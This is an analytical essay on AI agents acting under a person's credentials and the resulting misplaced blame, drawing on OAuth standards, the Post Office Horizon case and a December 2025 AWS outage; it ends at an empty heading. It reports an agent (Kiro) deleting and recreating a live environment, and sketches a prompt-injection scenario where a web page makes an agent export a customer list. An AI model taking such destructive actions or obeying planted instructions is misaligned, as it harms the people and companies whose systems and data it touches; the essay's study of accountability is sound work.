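# Logging AI Agents' Actions Under a Person's Identity: Accountability or Misplaced Blame

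## What a log entry in a person's name does and does not show

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps, such as sending mail or changing files, toward a goal someone gave it. An agent needs permission to use a company's systems, and it often borrows that permission from an employee. These systems usually keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what. When an agent works with borrowed access, the audit trail may list the employee as the one who acted. Managers, investigators and courts rely on these records to decide who must explain an event and who must pay for it. They may identify the right person this way, or they may blame someone who had little control over what happened, which makes the practice a concern for computer security, law and ethics.

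In an invented example, an agent exports a company's whole customer list from its sales database at 2 a.m. It uses an employee's access token, a digital pass that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do and for whom. The database adds one line to its log with the time, the employee's account name, the word "export" and the name of the list, but nothing to show that an agent was involved.

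At least four different scenarios could have produced exactly the same log entry. The employee may have asked for the export the evening before. The agent may have misread a request, fetching every record when the employee typed "get the customer numbers ready for tomorrow" and meant a total. A web page that the agent opened during another task may have contained instructions to export the list, an attack known as prompt injection. Or a thief may have copied the token and used it with their own agent.

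Misread instructions, prompt injection and stolen credentials are ordinary risks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that clicking a button gives a definite instruction, whereas an agent must infer what a person wants from loosely worded text, a voice command or a forwarded email thread. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites demonstrations of prompt injection against Slack's AI assistant and a ServiceNow product, and describes stolen machine credentials as a main route for state espionage.

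### How an agent comes to act as a person

An agent usually gets access to a person's account through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without being given the password. For example, an employee tells an agent to connect to the sales database. The employee logs in and agrees to a list of permissions the agent needs. An authorization server then gives the agent an access token, a digital pass that the agent attaches to every later request. The database checks that the token is valid, finds the employee's identity in it and writes the employee's name in the log.

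Many of these passes are bearer tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, explains that a program can present a bearer token without further proof of eligibility. A stolen copy therefore works until the token expires or someone cancels it. The standard also allows for refresh tokens, which let a program keep working after the user has left, so an agent can be active in a sales database at 2 a.m.

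Other agents work without a token, in a browser where the employee has already logged in, clicking and typing as the employee would. South gives OpenAI's Operator as an example and thinks such an agent's actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's. Some companies give the agent a person's own credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) criticises this workaround because it destroys attribution "exactly where it matters".

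Engineers call this arrangement impersonation and contrast it with delegation. Jones and colleagues define both terms using the example of a program A that calls a service on behalf of a user B. Under impersonation, A receives a credential that identifies B, and A is "indistinguishable from B" within the rights the credential covers. The issuer can restrict the credential to certain tasks, a short period or a single use. This limits the damage A can do, but the service still receives only B's name. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A acts as B's representative, for instance because the credential identifies both.

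In the 2 a.m. case, delegation would put the agent's identifier in the log next to the employee's, so an investigator could see that software had made the export. The investigator might also be able to tell a thief's export from the agent's, if the stolen pass did not work without the agent's own credentials. But the entry would not show whether the employee had deliberately requested the export, the agent had misread a request, or someone had planted an instruction, because in all three cases the same agent acted for the same employee.

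Impersonation may not hide the agent from every record. *Five Primitives* says that an agent's action under a person's credential looks like the person's own in every downstream log. South writes only that services "often" log the two alike, which seems the safer claim. Jones and colleagues note that some parts of the identity system may have information that an impersonation is taking place, although the standard does not require it. The server that issued the token may therefore hold a record that the database lacks, and an investigator who requests only the database log would miss it.

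In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still seeking public views on how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorization. It asked the question in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which also proposed to study how access systems could tell agents from people. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

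### Attribution, accountability, blame and liability

Attribution means finding out which person or system carried out an action. Accountability means having to explain the action and accept its consequences. Blame is the judgment that someone was at fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without fault, as when an employer must pay for an accident that a worker caused.

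The 2 a.m. log line supports attributing the action only to an account. To identify the person behind it, an investigator has to establish who or what held the token. Showing that the person was at fault requires several more facts, none of which a database normally records.

Security engineers often use "accountability" to mean attribution, which makes it easy to skip the steps between the two. The NIST glossary defines accountability as the property that ensures that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". The same entry includes a definition from a communications security manual, under which an individual entrusted with equipment is answerable to the proper authority for its loss or misuse. Another definition combines the two ideas, describing the tracing of activities to individuals "who may then be held responsible for their actions". When an agent impersonates an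 employee, its action traces uniquely to the employee, so the log appears to meet the tracing definition but identifies the wrong entity.

Even a log with the correct name at every step may not show who authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request passing from a person to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent, a search agent and finally a tool that writes to a database. Each has a valid identity, but nothing preserves the chain from the final write back to the task the person approved. The paper calls this the attribution gap.

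The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum also distinguished accountability from liability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes her work, liability means looking for a person to blame and to compensate the injured, and once that person is found, the others are no longer held responsible. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome. A log with room for one name suits the search for a single culprit fairly well, but is of little use for the wider inquiry Nissenbaum had in mind.

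### When blame is misplaced

Blame is misplaced when a person's share of it exceeds what their causal role, foresight, practical control and duty justify.

Causal role, foresight and control come from moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of responsibility require a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports only two conditions, control and awareness. The causal condition is worth keeping when assigning blame for a particular event, because a wrongly accused person will first want to say that they had no part in it. Duty must be added because people can be at fault for failing to act, and whether an omission counts as a failure depends on what their role required.

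In the 2 a.m. case, the employee has some causal role in nearly every version because the agent got its token from them, but that alone justifies very little. Foresight depends on what the employee could reasonably have known. They might know that agents misread vague requests, but they could hardly know that a particular web page contained planted text. Practical control means the power to prevent or stop the event with the time, information, tools and authority the person had, so a stop button in an app gives a sleeping employee no control. Duty includes keeping the token safe and, if the job included it, reading the agent's plan before leaving it to run.

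Responsibility for the export depends on earlier choices as well as on control at the time. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash but chose earlier to drink. An employee who gave the agent access to the entire customer database when it needed only a calendar made a similar choice, unless the consent screen offered everything or nothing.

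The blame then differs from case to case. An employee who ordered the export knowing that company rules forbade it deserves most of the blame. The misreading is partly the fault of the employee who wrote a vague request, the developer who sold a product that acts on a guess without asking, and the company that let software export every customer record with no second check. In the planted instruction case, the attacker is most to blame, but whoever decided that an agent with access to the customer list should also read the open web may share responsibility. In the theft case, blame depends on how the thief got the token. An employee who pasted it into a shared document is more at fault than one whose token leaked from the supplier's server.

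The kind of carelessness also matters. Joel Feinberg's 1968 analysis of liability, as summarised in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, requires that the harm be of the sort that the faulty act made likely. Suppose the employee left an agent connected overnight, breaking a rule that existed only to save on computing bills. The breach made a large bill likely, so on this analysis it would not by itself make the employee liable for a leak.

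A record of approvals can mislead just as a record of actions can. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which the agent may do through hundreds of separate operations within seconds. If the system asked for consent to each one, the analyst would soon approve them by reflex. The log would then show hundreds of approvals in the analyst's name, though the analyst had very little practical control over any of the operations.

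### Why blame settles on the nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, while rules and habits leave responsibility with the person at the controls. After a failure, the operator is easy to find, while the others are distant in time and place. When people then speak of "human error", she observes, they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's. The operator is held responsible for everyone's part in the failure, despite having limited knowledge and limited power to intervene.

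Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic shutdown worked, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room was connected to them. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote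 that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. It later emerged that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

Her second example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French investigators' report. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story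 that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also finds the pattern in certification rules. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching a machine for a long time. But certification does not cover the handover, so when it goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

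Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens, though Elish also applies the idea to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. She is writing more about public perceptions than court judgments, and she accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press coverage and lawsuits focused on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had passed and fault had been assigned. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised event.

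That inference matters for logs because a log is available within minutes. The official investigators at Three Mile Island and in the Air France case recorded the faults in design and equipment, but the headlines left out much of that detail. A single log line in an employee's name contains even less detail than the headlines did. The employee is also in a weaker position in one respect, because the operators and pilots Elish describes at least had their hands on the controls.

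### The case for a named human

Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice, but she objects to which humans get the blame. Others think the absence of a name is the greater danger.

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose that every agent in a company have a "designated human accountability owner". The company would keep a registry of each agent's owner, purpose and permissions, and nobody could deploy an agent without a documented business reason, a named owner and a security review. They argue that when an agent causes harm, responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and operators until nobody faces consequences, and failures then multiply. They rate this risk as critical.

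Their view has considerable merit. People who suffer harm need someone to go to, and Chocron, Gressel and Oprea (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that victims can often observe what an agent did without being able to find the account behind it. A name in the log also matters before anything goes wrong. Nissenbaum called accountability "a powerful tool for motivating better practices", and an employee who expects to answer for an agent's exports has a reason to grant it narrower access and to read what it plans to do overnight. The employee is often well placed to do this because they know better than the database supplier or the developer what the task required.

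Naming a human also removes the excuse that the computer is to blame. Nissenbaum listed this excuse among four barriers to accountability, along with the number of people involved, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, and companies that claim ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for it. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders have argued instead that people can call a sufficiently autonomous program morally accountable and correct or delete it, so they need not find a human culprit at any cost. Deborah Johnson replied that this draws attention away from those who build, deploy and use the program, and leaves open who should make amends. Johnson's argument about amends is stronger, because deleting the agent would do nothing for the customers on the exported list.

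The argument from care has a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in passing that the prospect of punishment may encourage a company to build safer products, or to find ways of shifting the blame. A company could easily shift it to a junior employee whose name is in a log. Kurtz and Krawiecka's list of risks includes "human oversight nominalism", where an organisation appoints someone to oversee an AI system without giving that person the means to do it. They also report that machine identities, which include agents, service accounts and automated workflows, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. If a company gave every machine identity a human owner, each person would have more than 80 to look after on average, and few of them would probably have much practical control.

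Still, the owner they propose differs from the name in the 2 a.m. log. The company appoints the owner in advance and for a stated purpose, whereas the database records whoever's token the agent happened to present. After an incident, investigators identify the agent, reconstruct what it did and look for governance failures before they assign accountability, to the organisation as well as to the owner.

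A company can name a human in its records without having the agent act under that person's identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each agent have a persistent identifier linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour, and that agents never use the credentials of the person they serve. The 2 a.m. log entry would then contain the agent's identifier, and the company could use the registry to find the owner, who might not be the employee.

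## The Post Office Horizon records and the subpostmasters

Subpostmasters run most of Britain's local post offices under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. Each one is responsible for the cash and stock in a branch, much as the human owner that Kurtz and Krawiecka propose would be responsible for an AI agent. From late 1999 the Post Office put a computer system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu, into its branches to record sales and keep the accounts. Many branches then had less cash than Horizon's figures showed. The Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmasters and prosecuted hundreds of them.

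In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon in a case that Alan Bates and other subpostmasters brought. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the judge, Fraser (2019), found that faults in the system had changed branch accounts, that Fujitsu's staff could add entries to those accounts remotely, and that these staff routinely blamed users for problems they could not explain.

### From a cash count to a criminal charge

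Everyone who served at a counter logged on under a user name, and Horizon recorded each transaction against the name logged on at the time. When a clerk sold a book of stamps, Horizon subtracted one book from the recorded stock and added its price to the recorded cash. It used these entries to calculate what the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the staff counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures.

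If a branch held £2,000 less cash than Horizon recorded, it had a shortfall. A thief might have taken the money, a clerk might have handed out too much change, or Horizon might have recorded a transfer twice. The cash count would be the same in all three cases.

The standard contract for most of this period made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and required them to repay these losses without delay. Under that wording, they owed nothing until someone established carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated a Horizon shortfall as the subpostmaster's loss unless they could prove otherwise. A subpostmaster could pay the difference at once or "settle centrally", which left it as a debt to the Post Office. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, so subpostmasters raised objections through a telephone helpline. The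 Post Office later argued in court that a completed trading statement had the legal status of a settled account.

Some subpostmasters signed off accounts that they knew did not match the cash, so that they could open the next morning. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting on top of the debt. According to Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), the Post Office's auditors could arrive at any time to count the cash, and the company could suspend a subpostmaster over what they found. The Post Office brought many of the resulting prosecutions itself. It used Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing, and it accused the person who had been in charge of that money.

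In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch in Surrey, of theft after Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave expert evidence for the Post Office. That March, Jenkins had written an email about a fault known as Callendar Square, after a branch in Falkirk. The fault could hide a transfer between two stock units, leading staff to repeat the transfer. Jenkins concluded that the fault was irrelevant to West Byfleet because Fujitsu had fixed it in March 2006, months before the period that the branch's transaction logs covered.

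He may have been right about the dates, but his email did not mention that the fault had affected at least 30 branches and caused errors in the accounts of 19. Fujitsu's support staff knew by February 2006 that the fault had existed for years. In January 2019, the Post Office's solicitors were still telling the claimants that it was known to have affected only one branch.

The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. In May 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) gives the results for England and Wales up to May 16, 2025. The ministry had received 944 records of people who might have been convicted because of Horizon, though 40 were too incomplete for it to trace the person. Other people had come forward themselves or through Royal Mail. The ministry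 found that the Act had cleared 605 people of 2,157 convictions. The courts had already cleared another 101 people.

By January 2026 the Act had cleared 611 people, according to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Including people cleared by the courts, the total for England and Wales is about 712. Scotland has a separate Act, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports 64 quashed convictions among 100 cases by February 2026. That brings the total for Great Britain to roughly 775 people. Northern Ireland's cases, which fall under the Westminster Act, would add to it.

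These figures exclude some prosecutions. The government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Act for England and Wales covers only cases that the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service brought. Most people who lost money were never convicted. The government had paid about £1,666 million to over 13,300 claimants by the end of July 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

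### Whose identity an inserted entry carried

Fujitsu's support staff sometimes repaired a branch's accounts by inserting entries that nobody at the branch had typed. Whether such an entry appeared in a subpostmaster's name depended on the version of Horizon and on where the staff inserted it.

Until 2010 the Post Office used the version of Horizon now called Legacy Horizon. Every counter stored records and copied them to the branch's other counters and to Fujitsu's central servers. *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017) describes how each record carried the number of the machine that created it, from 1 to 31 for a counter and from 32 to 63 for a central server. An entry that Fujitsu inserted at a central server therefore carried a number that no counter could have. Fujitsu's procedures also required staff to record who made the entry, but that information appeared only in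 the raw audit data, not in the standard extracts.

*Second Witness Statement of Stephen Paul Parker*, by the man who headed Fujitsu's support for the Post Office, says staff could also insert an entry through a counter inside the branch. According to Parker, the branch's transaction log then attributed the entry to whoever was logged on there, or showed no user name if nobody was. He added that staff marked such entries in the audit trail, for instance with a support user's ID or the incident number. A subpostmaster reading the branch's own log could still have found a transaction in their name that they had never made.

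Fraser considered Parker a very unsatisfactory witness. In an earlier statement, Parker had called a former colleague, Richard Roll, inaccurate and misleading for saying that Fujitsu could insert transactions, even though Parker knew it could. His description of the user names is easier to believe because it was an admission against his employer's interest.

Parker's figures are much weaker. He reported that staff had inserted data at counters 14 times and that only one case involved transactions. The search behind those figures omitted "RiposteImport", one of the commands staff used to insert data, and Fraser called the exercise wholly deficient. Parker's list also leaves out a 2007 currency correction that Fujitsu's own incident record describes as a message inserted on the counter. How often Fujitsu's work was recorded under a subpostmaster's name is therefore unknown.

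Horizon Online, which replaced the older system in 2010, kept the branches' records in a central database. Support staff could use a correction tool to add a "balancing transaction". Bond Dickinson's *Remote Access Rider*, an undated draft by the Post Office's solicitors, says the branch's log showed these entries under a user ID in the form SUPPORTTOOLUSER99Q, not under the name of anyone at the branch. The lawyers were arguing their client's case, but Fraser's description of the tool fits theirs, since the tool's design document let an account called SUPPORTTOOLUSER insert entries.

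The Post Office admitted to only one balancing transaction that changed a branch's accounts. Its solicitors counted 2,297 uses of the balancing transaction tool, and said the rest had no effect on the accounts and mostly unlocked stock units. Torstein Godeseth, a Fujitsu witness, agreed in court that this unlocking used a type of command that the tool's design did not allow.

Some Fujitsu administrators could also alter the Horizon Online database directly. In theory, an administrator could have replaced a counter's records with forgeries that looked like the branch's own work. Jenkins thought this would be very difficult and almost certain to be discovered, because the forger would have to recreate the digital signatures on a whole session of records before the nightly backup. However, from 2010 to July 2015 the system recorded when administrators logged on and off but not what they did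 in between. Neither Jenkins nor the solicitors describes a case of such forgery.

| System | How Fujitsu made the entry | Identity on the entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | Inserted at a central server | The server's number; the staff member's details appeared only in raw audit data | Jenkins |
| Legacy Horizon | Inserted at a branch counter | Whoever was logged on at the counter, or no user name | Parker |
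| Horizon Online | Balancing transaction | SUPPORTTOOLUSER99Q or similar | Bond Dickinson |
| Horizon Online | Direct change by an administrator | No fixed identity; a forgery could have looked like the branch's work | Jenkins |

The insertions at branch counters most closely resemble an AI agent using a person's credentials, which engineers call impersonation. In Horizon Online, a subpostmaster could at least see from the support ID that the entry was not theirs. But the ID was the name of a tool, and an investigator would have needed Fujitsu's internal records to find the engineer who had used it.

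### Two repairs

On November 26, 2007, someone at a branch scanned a second pouch of foreign currency before Horizon had finished processing the first. Horizon recorded a sale of 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, with no matching payment. If no one had corrected this, the branch would have shown an unexplained gain of about that amount.

Fujitsu decided, with the Post Office's approval, to cancel the faulty entry with an equal and opposite one. It attached to the new entry a comment that the branch could not see. A Fujitsu employee wrote in the incident record that the branch did not know of the problem and "it's best that the branch is not advised". If staff inserted the entry at the counter, as the record suggests, the branch's log would, according to Parker, have shown it under the name of whoever was logged on.

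The repair went wrong. Staff had made a separate correction, for 2,080 dollars, to the Post Office's central accounts. Two days later they noticed that the branch had a loss of 1,000 dollars. Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support specialist, wrote that this appeared to be a genuine loss at the branch. Fraser called that statement "simply insupportable", because the loss roughly matched the difference between the two corrections. Godeseth reread the record overnight and agreed that the repair appeared to have caused the loss. The Post Office's barrister later offered another explanation, but Fraser found that the documents contradicted it.

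The subpostmaster could have contributed to this only by scanning a barcode too early. They could not have foreseen that doing so would produce half a transaction, or known that Fujitsu had then changed their accounts. A careful cash count would have shown that dollars were missing, but not why.

The admitted balancing transaction concerned a branch using Horizon Online in March 2010. A subpostmaster was moving £4,000 from one stock unit to another when the system crashed. It printed two receipts for the same transfer, and the branch's accounts showed a loss of £4,000. When Fujitsu requested permission to correct the accounts, it attributed the loss to "a system fault", in which Horizon had recorded £4,000 leaving one unit and £8,000 arriving in the other. The subpostmaster reported the problem, and Fujitsu scheduled the correction for eight days after the crash.

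Fujitsu's engineers spent weeks trying to find the cause. In one entry in the incident record, someone asked why the problem kept happening. On April 23 an engineer conceded that they could not fully explain the problem, and the same day someone changed the field for the cause of the defect to "General – User". Six weeks earlier, Fujitsu had recorded the system as the cause. In Fraser's view, nothing in the material suggested that the user had caused the incident in any way.

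The staff did not keep that label. They went on arguing over how to classify the incident, partly because closing it as a duplicate would have counted against the person who had passed it on. They closed it on May 4 as a fault for which Fujitsu had released a software fix.

### User error as the default finding

From 2000, several other subpostmasters reported phantom transactions, sales that appeared on the screen although nobody had pressed anything. One left his office for an hour and returned to find 141 first-class stamps on the screen. Support staff told him this was user error, and when he tried to complain, they noted that they thought he was "complaining unjustly".

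Engineers from the maintenance company ROMEC then visited the branch and saw phantom transactions. The subpostmaster left the screen on overnight as requested, and a Fujitsu employee observed activity that looked like someone pressing it, with no sign of human interference. According to later entries in the same incident record, however, user error could account for every case. Fujitsu closed the incident as "No Fault in Product".

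At another branch, staff suspected a faulty touch screen and replaced it. When that brought no measurable improvement, they wrote that "it has to be assumed that the problems were user related", although they had ruled out only one possible fault. The log would presumably also have recorded an unwanted sale under the name of the person logged on, so it could not have been used to disprove their conclusion.

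In the clearest example, from November 2013, a subpostmaster reported that a branch kept showing sudden losses, of £2,000, £4,000 and once £8,000. He ran two other post offices without the problem. Post Office staff visited the branch and ruled out user error, and the incident record included their finding. Chambers wrote that she could not tell why the figures did not match, and that the branch needed to check its entries and investigate the anomalies. She closed the incident with "General – User" as its cause. Fraser remarked that nobody could sensibly explain how a subpostmaster was supposed to investigate anomalies that the system itself appeared to generate.

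He concluded that Fujitsu's staff routinely recorded "user error" because they could not explain what had happened, and that this seemed to have become "a default setting". Amazon also used the phrase "user error" to explain an outage in December 2025. The Horizon records are a reason to ask what evidence supports such a finding, though Amazon's use of the phrase is not evidence that it has the same habit.

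Parker defended the reasoning, arguing that if a careful investigation found no software fault, human error was by far the most likely explanation. He thought hidden faults were unlikely because so many subpostmasters used the system and reported problems.

The argument depends on how good the investigations were, because finding no fault is strong evidence of a user's mistake only if engineers find nearly every fault they look for. But Fraser found that Horizon had more faults than Fujitsu knew of, even by the lower count of the Post Office's own expert. Parker used the closure codes to count software errors for the trial, so every fault that staff had closed under another heading made Horizon look more reliable. Fraser gave Parker's count no weight.

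The incidents do not show how often Fujitsu blamed the wrong person, because the subpostmasters' lawyers chose many of these incidents for cross-examination. Some shortfalls must also have come from ordinary mistakes or theft. But in the worst cases, Fujitsu had the engineers' observations and the auditors' findings in the incident records, and the staff who chose the final label disregarded them.

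### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Horizon was ordinary faulty software that did not interpret requests or choose steps toward a goal, and much of the money it showed as missing had never existed. By contrast, when an AI agent exports a customer list under an employee's account, the export really happens, and the log entry may be accurate in every detail except who acted. An employee who challenges the entry has to show who or what used their account.

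The Post Office's conduct did as much harm as its records. It claimed money from subpostmasters, investigated them and often prosecuted them, so it had a financial interest in cases where it also had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the accused.

In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault in Horizon Online that could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen while it remained in the Post Office's central accounts. It had affected about 40 branches and caused a total loss of about £20,000. According to the meeting notes, the fault could affect ongoing legal cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". Those present recommended recovering or refunding the money through the normal process, even though the branches' own accounts showed no discrepancy. The Post Office did not publicise the fault to subpostmasters. Godeseth testified that there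 was a fear that some subpostmasters might exploit it to defraud the company. That fear might justify some delay in announcing a fault, but hardly silence while courts were trying people on Horizon's figures.

The Post Office also denied for years that anyone could change branch records from outside the branch. Its solicitors conceded in a draft that some of its past statements "might not have been correct", and said this was because it had relied on what Fujitsu told it. A better log would have helped a subpostmaster only if the Post Office had been willing to hand it over and believe it.

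### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors using a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

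Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence otherwise. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable. The presumption developed around devices such as clocks and traffic lights, whose failures people tend to notice. A subpostmaster could see only that the cash did not match Horizon's figures. The evidence of a fault was in Fujitsu's incident records, which the Post Office at first dismissed as irrelevant even in the civil case that Fraser heard.

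In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption for criminal trials. That July, a public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the scandal's human impact and on compensation. According to one chapter, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme*, 111 people had claimed compensation after the courts quashed their convictions. The inquiry left the conduct of the Post Office and Fujitsu for later. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated on October 13, 2026, reports the government's progress on the inquiry's recommendations.

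The presumption would matter differently to an employee on trial over something an agent did. The court could presume that the database had correctly logged the employee's account, and might well be right. But the employee would still need records from their company or the agent's supplier to show that software had been using the account.

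## The AWS outage of December 2025 and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage after engineers let an AI agent change a live system. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon makes, uses and sells. Amazon blamed "user error", saying that an engineer's role, the AWS term for a set of permissions, allowed too much. Fujitsu's staff, by contrast, had used that label for Horizon faults they could not explain.

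### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these people said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections on which a service runs. The outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

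In a rebuttal published on its website around February 20, Amazon described an extremely limited event that affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their AWS spending, and none had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon wrote that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not dispute the reported 13 hours or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It told the Financial Times it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and so conceded that they were.

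The accounts differ more over the second outage, which reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds and removes groups of resources from a template. Quinn gives no source for this. Quinn also objects to the figure of 39 regions, arguing that mainland China is a separate part of AWS and that Cost Explorer went down for all of it, but Amazon says the outage affected only one of its two regions there.

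Neither side is impartial. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, and outsiders cannot judge how much the anonymous employees saw firsthand. Both sides agree that Kiro was in use, that the engineer had too much access, and that Cost Explorer went down in part of China, so these are the safest points to rely on.

### How the agent came to hold the engineer's role

In AWS, a role might allow whoever holds it to read a database's settings and restart its servers, but not to delete anything. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that an identity that assumes a role receives a session with all of that role's permissions. The session comes with temporary keys, which software on the engineer's computer uses to sign each request. AWS carries out the request if the signature is valid and the role permits the action.

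A coding agent started on the same laptop can use the same keys, which makes this a case of impersonation. If the agent issues a command to delete a server, AWS checks whether the role may delete servers. It does not check whether a person or a program wrote the command unless an administrator has added a special rule. Even when an agent connects through the server that AWS provides for this purpose, AWS tells customers that the server "uses your credentials", so the agent's request needs the same permissions as a direct one.

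Amazon has not explained exactly how Kiro got its access in December. But the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved had not needed it. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These statements are consistent if the role let its holder change the live system without a reviewer. In that case, the engineer or any program using the engineer's role could have made the change alone.

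The two-person rule is also weaker than it looks when one of the two workers is an agent. When an agent writes a change and an engineer lets it run, at most one person has considered it, compared with two when an engineer writes the change and a colleague reviews it. The engineer might feel like the reviewer, but AWS would receive requests from a single role and could not tell whether anyone had reviewed them.

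AWS now gives administrators a partial remedy. It labels every request an agent makes through one of the connecting servers that AWS manages, so an administrator can write a rule that blocks labeled deletions but allows others. Amazon has not said whether Kiro's requests in December went through such a server.

AWS also previewed separate credentials for agents at its annual conference in December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes the company's principle that each agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit would not have prevented the deletion, because the engineer already had too much access. KBY Technologies warns that an agent running under a broad role can do everything the role permits, whatever identity the agent has.

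A narrower role would have worked better. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that one of Kiro's own teams uses to investigate faults. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, posts its diagnosis on a ticket and leaves the decision to the engineer on call. An agent with that role could not delete an environment, whatever its diagnosis. The restriction is a minor limitation for this team because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. An agent that repairs systems has to be able to change them, so its role is harder to narrow.

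### What CloudTrail records about a role

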